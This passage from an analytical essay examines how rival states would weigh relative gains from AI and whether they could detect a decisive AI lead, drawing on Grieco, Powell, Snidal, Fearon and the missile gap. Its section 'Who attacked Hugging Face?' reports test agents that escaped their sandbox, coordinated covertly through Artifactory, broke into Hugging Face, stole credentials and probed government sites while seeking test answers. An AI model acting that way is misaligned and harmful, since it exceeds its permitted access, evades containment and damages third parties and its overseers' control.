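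If a deal gives the leader 10 and the rival 4, it is worth 4 − 6*k* to the rival, where *k* is the weight the rival puts on the gap between their gains. The rival accepts only if *k* is below 2/3. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth −2, so the rival would rather both sides got nothing.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two gains. If AI made both gains ten times larger, 100 for the leader and 40 for the rival, the rival would still refuse at any *k* above 2/3. If the leader gained ten times as much as the rival, the threshold would fall to 1/9. On Grieco's formula, then, larger total gains would not win over a reluctant rival unless its share also grew.

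Grieco tested his theory on trade between the United States and the European Community in the 1980s. The Tokyo Round trade talks had produced six codes to limit trade barriers other than tariffs. The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, while those on technical standards and government purchasing worked less well. According to Knowt's summary of his argument, the Europeans gained a great deal from the latter two but resisted going further because they expected the Americans to gain more. If true, this would be striking, since the two sides were allies against the Soviet Union. But European firms that sold to their own governments also had an ordinary commercial reason to oppose American competitors, so fear of American power may explain little of the resistance.

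Grieco expected *k* to be lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher for a state in decline or when the other side can easily turn its gains into military strength. Gains from AI seem fairly easy to convert, because a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in a power station's. So a rival should worry more about a lead in AI than about an equally profitable lead in furniture.

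### Why a state that wants only safety still watches the gap

In Grieco's formula, concern about the gap is part of what a state wants. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced that concern to the constraints a state faces. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but one that gains more now may be able to use force against the other later. They can cooperate even when one gains much more than the other if the losses from fighting would outweigh what it could win, but not if those losses would be small.

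For example, suppose a rival has 20 units of wealth and doesn't care how much the leader has. A deal would raise the rival's wealth to 24, but it would also strengthen the leader so much that the leader might conquer the rival and take everything. If the rival faces no such danger without the deal, it should refuse once the chance of conquest is above one in six. If it valued its survival more than its wealth, so that conquest would be as bad as losing 100 units, it should refuse at a chance of just over 4%.

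An outsider who saw the rival refuse the deal could not tell whether it feared conquest or hated being second, but the two motives call for different responses. A rival that feared conquest would accept the same deal if the leader made conquest harder, for example by leaving the rival's nuclear weapons secure, while a rival that cared about rank would still refuse.

A 2025 blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws on this work to argue that scholars have confused cause and effect. In its account, a state's concern about relative gains results from its security environment, so scholars should try to explain that concern rather than assume it. Waltz's version of the argument is similarly conditional. In a passage quoted by the Open University, he wrote that large gains for both sides won't produce cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use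 its increased capabilities".

Nuclear weapons make conquest extremely dangerous for the attacker, which is part of why China can trade with a richer United States without much fear of invasion. A decisive AI advantage would let its holder use force against any country with little loss to itself. If Powell is right, a government that had never cared about rank would start to behave as if it did as a rival's lead came closer to decisive. McLeod (1996), in *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline*, observes that both sides of the debate accept that concern about relative gains varies with circumstances, but think it varies too little to upset their conclusions. That may be reasonable for trade within Europe, where much of the debate took place, but it is much less reasonable for a technology that might disarm a great power.

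States often cooperate despite a temptation to cheat because they expect to meet again, and cheating would lose them the benefits of future cooperation. This incentive is weak if a state can win outright by cheating. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that the game changes when one player can eliminate the other. A leading state that could overthrow a rival's government would not have to worry about how that government behaved later.

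Rivals with fixed interests can also make each other less safe well before any of them can conquer another. In James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states arm to deter an attack because they don't know whether others want their territory. Paying for the weapons makes the status quo less attractive, so each state has less to lose from a war, which gives the others more reason to arm.

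In an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons to care about the gap (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). The American reaction to Japan in the late 1980s supports his objection. Many Americans resented Japan's success in memory chips and consumer electronics, although nobody expected a Japanese invasion. Some worried about American weapons that needed Japanese chips, but others simply didn't like losing. Fear of force probably explains most of a rival's concern about a near-decisive lead, while pride and bargaining power explain more of its concern about an ordinary one.

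### Do more states make the gap matter less?

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much weaker one among more. With more states, one that stays out of a deal to avoid falling behind a partner may fall behind everyone else.

A rival might compare its gain with the average gain of all the other states. In the deal in which the leader gains 10 and the rival 4, that average is 10 if there are no other states. If a third state stays out and gains nothing, the average falls to 5, and the rival now accepts at any *k* below 4. If a fourth state also gains nothing, the average falls to 3.3. The rival then gains more than the average, so it accepts however much it cares about the gap. South Korea might reason like this about an American offer of advanced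 chips, since it would fall further behind the United States but move ahead of neighbours that refused.

The result is weaker if one competitor matters more than the rest. If the rival puts 90% of the weight on the leader and 10% on everyone else, it refuses at any *k* above 0.8, which is not much higher than the original 2/3. China's position is closer to this, since pulling ahead of Brazil would matter little to it if the United States could disarm it. Snidal accepts that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are central, and the United States and China are the two central states in AI.

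Concern about the gap harms cooperation most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. It matters much less when neither side is much tempted to cheat. For instance, the United States and China would each gain from stopping terrorists who wanted to use AI to design a virus, and neither would gain much by letting them succeed, so agreements of that kind could survive a lot of rivalry.

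In the 1993 exchange, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended them and offered a further proof of his main result. But here that result depends on an assumption about how much China cares about each of its competitors, which a proof can't settle. Snidal's argument seems fairly strong for the middle powers and weak for China.

### Would abundance make sharing cheap?

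AI might create so much wealth that states would have little left to fight about. Rendall and colleagues mention this possibility and cite Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, who set out a version of it in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). The argument relies on diminishing returns. A country's first hospital does more good than its thousandth, so when wealth is abundant, a large share is worth nearly as much as all of it, and fighting for the rest puts that share at risk.

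Suppose the leader and the rival each have 50 units now, AI will multiply the total by 100, to 10,000, and a government values each doubling of its wealth equally. If the leader takes half, its wealth doubles about 6.6 times. If it takes 90%, its wealth doubles about 7.5 times, which is less than one extra doubling. If a failed attempt to take 90% would leave the leader with its original 50 units, the attempt is better than settling for half only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

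The leader would also lose little by being generous. If its income were 9,000 units, it could give its rival 50, as much as the rival's entire income before AI, and lose only about 0.6% of that income.

The high threshold for fighting comes from the assumption that the loser gets none of the new wealth. If the loser still received 10% of it, the leader would need only a 73% chance of success, the same as in a fight over the original 100 units in which the winner took 90 and the loser kept 10. So growth discourages a fight if the fight would destroy the growth or if governments reach a point where they don't want more wealth, but not if it only increases what the winner and loser would get by the same proportion.

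A leader with a decisive advantage would be almost certain to win a war, so even an 89% threshold would not restrain it. The argument works best before anyone has such an advantage, when both sides have a lot to lose from a war. Afterwards the rival would have to rely on the leader's goodwill, and a leader that could easily be generous might still not be. For example, in 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and most have never met it.

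### What growth cannot multiply

AI cannot produce more of everything that states want. Some goods are valuable to their owner partly because others don't have them. These are called positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch popularised in the 1970s. Only one country can be the strongest in the world, and a seat on a powerful committee is worth less if everyone has one. In a 1999 essay, Schweller argued that economic growth could intensify competition for positional goods, because states that have become rich can afford to pursue them.

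Territory is scarce for a simpler reason. AI could help China and Taiwan build many more chip factories, but it couldn't create a second Taiwan. Land also doesn't necessarily become easier to buy as countries grow richer. Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States for $25 million in 1917, but in 2019, when it was far richer, it refused even to discuss selling Greenland.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* distinguishes between a disputed good and the dividend from settling the dispute. In 1993, China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their contested border. Both may have benefited from better relations afterwards, but India still held less land than it claimed. AI could make the dividend from such settlements enormous. That would be enough only if a government were willing to trade land for money, and few governments will say openly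 that they are.

Control over rules is also hard to share. If one country decided which AI systems others could run, what those systems refused to do and who could inspect them, it could make everyone rich and still leave the other countries without a say. The Soviets had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, since they expected the Americans to dominate any international atomic authority.

Status is probably the easiest of these goods to share, because countries can be proud of different things. China could lead in robots and the United States in language models, and each could tell its citizens that it was ahead in the field that mattered. A decisive AI advantage would make this harder, since its holder could lead in any field it chose.

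### Can a leader make promises that last?

A leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would probably promise to share its wealth and not to attack. But a later government could break the promise, which is the commitment problem that Savic and Shirkey believe underlies all balancing. Even a small doubt about each new government adds up over time.

Suppose a rival thinks each new American president has a 90% chance of keeping the promise. If each of the five presidential elections over 20 years brings a new president, the promise has a 59% chance of surviving. Few governments would stake their existence on those odds, though they might accept them for a trade agreement.

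Recent history would not reassure them much. The United States agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and in 2018 a new president withdrew, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia took Crimea 20 years later. (Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so it may have given up less than it seems.)

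The United States after 1945 is a more encouraging case. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that it made its power acceptable by working through institutions such as NATO, which gave its allies a voice and made American policy more predictable. This probably helped, but the allies also needed protection from the Soviet Union. The United States needed them too and would have suffered if it had abandoned them, whereas a leader with a decisive AI advantage might not need anyone.

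A leader could make its promises more believable by putting factories, power stations and chips inside the rival's borders in advance, instead of offering a share of future income. It could also help the rival protect its nuclear forces, or give it joint control of the most capable AI systems. These steps would give the rival something it can keep or use if the leader changes its mind. But the leader can't fully dominate a rival that can punish a broken promise. Making a promise more believable therefore makes the leader's advantage less decisive, so a leader that wants to keep a decisive advantage can offer only weak promises.

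Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself offer a way out by enabling countries to make binding commitments. Two governments could, for example, hand enforcement of a treaty to an AI system that both had inspected and neither could change. But the leader would understand the system better than the rival did, and might be able to hide something in it or build a stronger system later. Rendall and colleagues add that binding commitments could serve coercion as well as cooperation, since a leader could bind itself to carry out a threat.

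They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. That would make foreign governments less secure too, because no court or legislature could make the dictator keep the country's commitments.

### Who can be bought off, and who can only be reassured

Governments and companies have said what they want from AI, and their statements give some idea of which offers might work. These statements are imperfect evidence, because a government that wants to dominate has good reason to say it wants only fairness.

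**Poorer states** mostly ask for things that a leader could provide. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion fund for AI development on the continent. In 2024 poorer countries supported both an American and a Chinese resolution on AI at the United Nations, each of which promised them help to use the technology. They also want more influence over the rules. But most have no prospect of leading in AI, and many urgently need electricity, clinics and schools, so a leader could probably buy the cooperation of most of them quite cheaply.

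**American allies** want prosperity and protection, but several also want a position of their own. Japan's government has said it wants the country to be the most AI-friendly in the world, which is compatible with using American models. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) says the country should make AI and not only take it from others. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went further in Paris in February 2025, saying that "global leadership is still up for grabs". The leading country could win over much of this group by offering chips, investment and a role in the supply chain. It would also have to reassure them that it wouldn't cut off access during a dispute, and that reassurance would matter more as they grew more dependent on it.

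**Companies** vary in whether their interest depends on the gap. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building AGI first. That describes a fixed interest in AGI turning out well, whoever builds it. But OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified, so the promise constrains it very little. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A company that wanted only to make better products would have less reason to want foreign rivals slowed. Most investors would give up first place for enough money, so companies should be easier to buy off than states. Founders who want to shape the future themselves may be an exception.

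China has interests of both kinds. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is a goal about rank. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Other countries could meet the demand for equal rights by giving China access to technology and a say in the rules, even if China did not lead. But China also claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, and the Communist Party wants to stay in power.

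More chips and trade might reduce China's grievances, but on their own they are unlikely to buy it off, because they would not protect the Party from an AI that could overthrow it. The Party's interest in survival is fixed, so the United States could in principle satisfy it without giving up an ordinary lead in AI. It would have to convince Chinese leaders that their nuclear forces and their control of the country were safe and would remain so under the next American president. China's desire for rank is harder to satisfy, but a government that feels safe can usually accept being second for a while.

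## Could rivals detect a decisive gain and tell what caused it?

A government can accept being second only if it knows roughly how far behind it is. To respond to a decisive gain in time, it must notice that a rival's capability has risen (detection) and establish what caused the gain or who was responsible for an act (attribution). AI makes both difficult. Rivals can see data centres being built a year or more in advance, but the ideas and unreleased models that might turn the chips inside into a decisive advantage are nearly invisible until someone uses them.

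### What data centres reveal

The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor, and are very hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual sites from satellite photographs and building permits. For instance, counting the cooling units on the roof makes it possible to estimate how much heat the chips give off, and so roughly how many chips there are. Chip sales and company accounts provide further evidence.

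This evidence arrives early, but it shows only how much AI a country could train or run. A data centre that trains a model for an army looks much like one that answers customers' questions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has few uses and needs distinctive plants. Military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same machines, so a rival would need access to companies' and armies' secrets to tell them apart. Even the chip counts can be very inaccurate because of smuggling.

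Better algorithms don't show up in a chip count. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, so if Chinese companies secretly made their training seven times as efficient, they could in principle cancel out the American advantage without adding chips. At the usual rate that would take almost two years, and human researchers would probably struggle to keep so much progress secret for that long. Automated researchers might need much less time, and they don't leak secrets by changing jobs or talking at conferences.

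Outsiders can miss an algorithmic advance even after its inventors publish it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million, far less than most people expected. Investors took little notice for a month. Then DeepSeek released R1, its app became popular, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Many of the people who panicked also missed the V3 paper's statement that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments.

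### What models and tests reveal

A published model is better evidence because anyone can try it. But its developer chooses when to publish, and top scores on the tests are nearing the maximum, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the horizon doubles every four months or so, as Anthropic estimated in June, a model with a 20-hour horizon would be almost seven months behind one with a 64-hour horizon. That is about the average American lead over China, and METR's tasks could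 not reliably distinguish the two models. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay people to spend weeks on each one and add them faster than the models improve.

Rendall and colleagues complain more broadly that assessments of AI lack rigour and are frequently wrong. They think rivals will reach different conclusions about who is stronger, so both could enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning. One of them might also be weaker than it thought because of a cyberattack it hadn't detected.

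The best evidence of a coming jump would be the share of AI research that AI itself does, because automated research is the most plausible route to very rapid progress. Outsiders must rely on the companies' own reports for this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

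These figures appeared quickly and would alarm a rival that took them at face value. But a company has reason to exaggerate such figures if it needs investors and to understate them if it fears regulation. A company or government about to take a decisive lead could also stop publishing.

Unreleased models are harder still to assess. OpenAI said that most of the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on an internal research model it never meant to release. Without the attack, foreign governments might never have heard of that model. OpenAI itself seems to have underestimated what the model could do. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters afterwards that models now have so many abilities that people can lose track of any one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

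Spies could fill some of these gaps. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. AI companies have not been very good at stopping it. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI chips and software in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. (A jury convicted him in January 2026.)

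But espionage helps a single government more than it helps a coalition. A government may expose its source if it shares what it has learned, and if it doesn't share, it is asking its allies to trust it. Good intelligence also doesn't guarantee a quick response, as Stalin's slow start on the bomb showed.

### Did AI cause the gain?

If a leader hides its models, rivals can still look for the models' effects, but most of these effects have several possible causes and tend to appear late.

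If American growth doubled, AI might be making workers more productive, but lower interest rates, cheap oil or the construction of data centres could have a similar effect. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Much of that spending was for AI, but it is little evidence of what AI can do. To separate productivity gains from the effect of this spending, a rival would have to look at industries that use AI but don't build it, and wait for several quarters of data, which statisticians then revise.

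Scientific results might give an earlier signal if the leader publishes them, but they are easy to oversell. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that an AI system had discovered 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found very little that was new, credible and useful. A rival that judged the gain by the number of discoveries would have greatly overestimated it. A laboratory could also make rivals likely to underestimate a gain by publishing an AI's best ideas under its human researchers' names.

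A rival could best judge its own danger from the military effects of a gain, but a government has strong reasons to conceal them. The US Air Force had the F-117 stealth aircraft in service in 1983 but did not acknowledge it until November 1988. An AI that could find submarines or shut down a command network would be easier to hide than an aircraft because nobody has to fly it where others might see it, so rivals might first see it work in a war.

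### Did the follower copy?

A leader has a similar problem telling why a follower caught up. If the follower copied, the leader can protect its lead by closing off the source. If the follower made its own discoveries, tighter security won't help much, and the lead was smaller than it looked.

American and Chinese companies disagree about what caused gains in AI, and much of the argument concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model probably contained some AI-written text, which could make two models sound alike even if nobody copied on purpose.

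Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical traces, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

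Even if Anthropic is right that the three companies copied answers, that doesn't show how much of their progress came from copying. Only the Chinese companies could find out, by training the same model again without the copied answers and comparing the two. The large difference between MiniMax and DeepSeek suggests that the share varies by company. DeepSeek also published R1's training method, and other developers have used similar methods successfully, which is hard to explain if R1's success came entirely from distillation.

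American companies that want tighter export controls benefit if Chinese progress looks like theft, while Chinese companies and officials would like it to look home-grown. It is probably a mixture of the two. American governments could make a serious mistake by assuming it was all copying, because they would then expect their lead to survive once they had stopped the copying.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

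Attribution also means working out who was behind an act. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and the attack on it in July 2026 shows how confusing this can be, even when the attacker wants to help. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The main events, mostly from OpenAI's technical report, were:

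- In May, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software. Some got onto the internet.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory, and shut it down. It restarted its hacking tests two days later.
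- From 8 July agents found new ways out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- On 17 July OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data.
- On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.
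- On 21 July OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly said on 16 July that an autonomous AI system drove the attack from start to finish. But the company had not worked out which model it was, or whether the attacker had rented or downloaded it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Recognising that an AI was at work was easier than identifying its owner, which took a week from the end of the attack, with the owner's cooperation. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have identified the owner alone, but probably more slowly.

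The motive was just as unclear to outsiders. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to break in anywhere. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that explanation.

Outsiders still depend on OpenAI for much of what they know about the incident. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the warning signs in May and June. OpenAI did not reveal until September that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

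A hostile government would not help its victim work out what had happened. In March 2020, Russian intelligence began spreading a back door through software updates from the American company SolarWinds. FireEye, a security company, discovered it that December, after it had reached several federal departments, and the US government formally blamed Russia in April 2021. Attribution therefore took about 13 months from the start of the operation, even though the United States has the largest intelligence budget in the world.

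### How much should a government believe an alarm?

Because each sign is unreliable, a government has to decide how seriously to take it. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival has made a decisive gain. Suppose also that its analysts would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival had made such a gain, and 10% of the time if it had not.

In 1,000 such situations, the rival would have made the gain in 50. The analysts would catch 40 of those gains but also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 situations. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be true, even with a fairly good warning system. The American system that detected the Soviet atomic test in 1949 had previously produced 111 false alerts.

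The answer depends heavily on what the government believed to begin with, as the table shows.

| Belief before any sign | After no alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 5% | 67% | 94% |

If China initially put the chance that the United States had pulled ahead at 20% and Brazil put it at 1%, the same alarm would leave China fairly sure that it had and Brazil fairly sure that it had not, and both would be reasonable. A second alarm would bring their estimates closer together, but only if it were independent of the first. Five news stories based on one company's blog post, for example, would count as one alarm.

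Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more real gains. If a government initially saw a 5% chance that a rival had made a decisive gain, and its analysts caught 95% of real gains but still raised false alarms in 10% of cases where there was no gain, an alarm would be correct 33% of the time. If the analysts still caught 80% of real gains but cut the false alarm rate to 2%, an alarm would be correct 68% of the time.

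### The missile gap

The United States spent several years worrying about a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) recounts how analysts lowered the forecast in steps. By February 1960 they expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961.

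In September 1961 they estimated the real number at 10 to 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, reprinted by the State Department). Even that was a little high. The 1960 forecast had been wrong by a factor of between 6 and 20.

The analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests, so they knew a lot about them, but they knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them. They reasoned that the Soviets could build a large force and had good reasons to want one. When they found no launch sites, they reasonably concluded that this didn't prove there were no missiles, since they could see only part of an enormous country. But this meant that unsuccessful searches did little to lower the estimate. In April 1960 a group of American military and intelligence analysts reported that the only working launch site was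 the test range, yet the official forecast barely changed before that year's presidential election.

The Soviet leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their clumsy first missiles and wait for a better one. American analysts understood Soviet capabilities but misjudged this decision. The agencies also disagreed in ways that suited their interests. In September 1961 the Air Force, which ran America's missiles and bombers, insisted that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, whereas the Army had often argued for lower numbers.

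John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s. Fear of the gap was only one reason for the deployment, but it pushed the United States, which was already the stronger side, to build faster. This gave the Soviets more reason to catch up.

American officials who infer a Chinese bid for superintelligence from China's talent and presumed ambitions reason much as the analysts did in 1957. They might be right, but little of their argument rests on evidence of what China is doing. The CIA (1975) attributed the missile dispute to a lack of information, which agents, intercepted messages and photographs had remedied by late 1961. Photographs would help less with AI. A launch site is large and stays in one place, so a photograph of an empty field is useful evidence that no site is there, but no photograph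 could show that a laboratory has not had a breakthrough.

### Hidden projects and war

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study how this kind of uncertainty leads to war. Many scholars had argued that a large, rapid change in power is enough to cause a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Debs and Monteiro point out that most such changes come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If rivals can see a government starting one, they can threaten to attack, which will usually deter it. If they can't, it may try to finish in secret and present them with the result. Rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone.

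A simplified version of their model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a leader and a rival each have 50 units of whatever they value. A secret AI project would use up 5 of the leader's units and shift 40 from the rival to the leader. An attack would stop the project, but each side would lose 20 units.

If the rival can see everything, it will attack any project, because attacking leaves it with 30 units instead of 10. The leader would end up with 25 units after an attack, so it never starts a project, and there is no war.

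If the rival can see nothing, peace breaks down. A leader that expected no attack would start the project and finish with 85 units, but a rival that expected a project would attack. If the leader were certain to be attacked whether or not it started a project, it would save its money, and then the rival would have no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably. With these numbers, the leader starts a project half the time and the rival attacks seven times in eight, so half of the attacks hit a leader that has not started a project.

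A rival that loses less by attacking will make more mistakes. If it lost only 10 units, it would attack on a 25% suspicion, and three-quarters of its attacks would hit an innocent leader. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was strong enough to attack without certainty, and it found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

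Imperfect detection can still keep the peace. In the example, a 58% chance of catching the project in time is enough to deter the leader, provided there are no false alarms. For AI, the chance is probably lower than that at the moment, at least for algorithms and unreleased models. Governments could raise that chance by agreeing to inspections.

In the model, whether the leader holds back also depends on the rival being willing to attack. If the rival would lose more than 40 units by attacking, it would do nothing even if it could watch the project day by day, and the leader would go ahead. China could easily lose that much in an open attack on the United States, since both have nuclear weapons. Better detection would then help rivals mainly by giving them time to build their own AI or form a coalition.

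### Late coalitions and mistaken ones

Poor detection could stop rivals from forming a coalition against a real lead, or prompt them to form one against a lead that doesn't exist. The evidence so far suggests that poor detection mostly delays coalitions, and that individual states make the mistakes.

Forming a coalition is harder than acting alone because it requires convincing several governments that start with different beliefs and can't see one another's intelligence. The United States responded to an imaginary missile gap by building its own missiles, which needed no foreign government's agreement. In February 2003 it presented its case on Iraq to the United Nations Security Council. The evidence was too weak to persuade France, Germany and Russia, which prevented a broad coalition, but the United States mistakenly went to war anyway, alongside Britain and a few others.

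Savic and Shirkey find that in the 1930s Britain and France were largely convinced that Hitler wanted to overturn the existing order, but put off confronting him partly because they were unsure how strong Germany had become. Rivals of an AI leader could easily end up in the same position, convinced that the leader was dangerous but unsure how much they needed to build.

Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes the race dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps is probably right that openness would help, but a race can be fast without being open, and competitors in a hurry usually have more to hide.

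A delay in detection also leaves rivals less time to respond when the leader is growing quickly. In the earlier example, a leader that doubled its strength every year passed a coalition with 48 usable units in about 3.2 months. If its rivals needed two months to notice, they would have about five weeks left to agree on a response. If they needed nine months, as FireEye did to find the Russian back door, the leader would already have about 67 units.

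## Would rivals sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme?

Rivals that can't catch up with a leader or form a coalition in time could try to slow it down by sabotage or preventive attack. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon works out when a state that expects to be overtaken has reason to fight, even if neither government is greedy or mistaken about the other's strength.

### Why a state might fight before it is overtaken

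In Fearon's model, a leader and a rival divide something valuable every year. The leader proposes a division, and the rival accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war decides the division from then on. The leader would win a war this year with probability *p*1, but from next year its chance rises to *p*2. It will then demand much more, and the rival will be too weak to refuse. The leader could promise to stay modest, but nobody could hold it to that. The rival therefore prefers war now if

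δ*p*2 − *p*1 > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here δ is how much the rival values next year compared with this year, and *c* is its cost of war, measured in years' worth of the disputed good.

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that the good is worth 10 times its yearly value over all time, and the leader's chance of victory will jump from 0.5 to 0.95. The rival should then fight if war costs it less than 4. If it gives in, the best it can get is the whole good this year and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1. If it fights, it can expect half of 10, minus the cost of war. The formula doesn't give this limit because it holds only while the leader's later demand is less than the whole good. With these numbers, the demand reaches the whole good when *c* is 0.5, and the leader can't take more than that. Applied to higher costs anyway, the formula has 0.355 on the left side and 0.01*c* on the right, which wrongly implies that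 the rival should fight at any cost below 35.5, more than three times the value of everything in dispute.

A state in this position "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side is stronger, as Fearon puts it, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is 1914, when Russia could not credibly promise to leave Austria's Balkan interests alone after the Russian army had grown.

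Powell (2006) argues that several kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had treated separately all arise from large, rapid shifts in power. Speed matters a great deal in the example. If the leader's chance rose from 0.5 to 0.95 in ten equal yearly steps, the leader could always offer enough to keep the peace, even if fighting did the rival no damage. But it might have to give the rival about 90% of the good in the first year and slowly reduce the share afterwards. Fearon also notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked.

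The rival would lose far more than 4 in a nuclear war. If the loss were 100, it would attack only if it thought the chance of nuclear escalation was below 4%. That probably rules out bombing American data centres, but perhaps not quiet interference with a training run.

The answer changes if the rival stands to lose its government as well as the disputed good. Suppose losing its government would add another 50 to its losses, and war had a 50% chance of preventing that. The rival would then accept a 29% chance of nuclear war. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone would attack an AI programme is about whether leaders would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their government's survival. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state finishes building a superintelligence.

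### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

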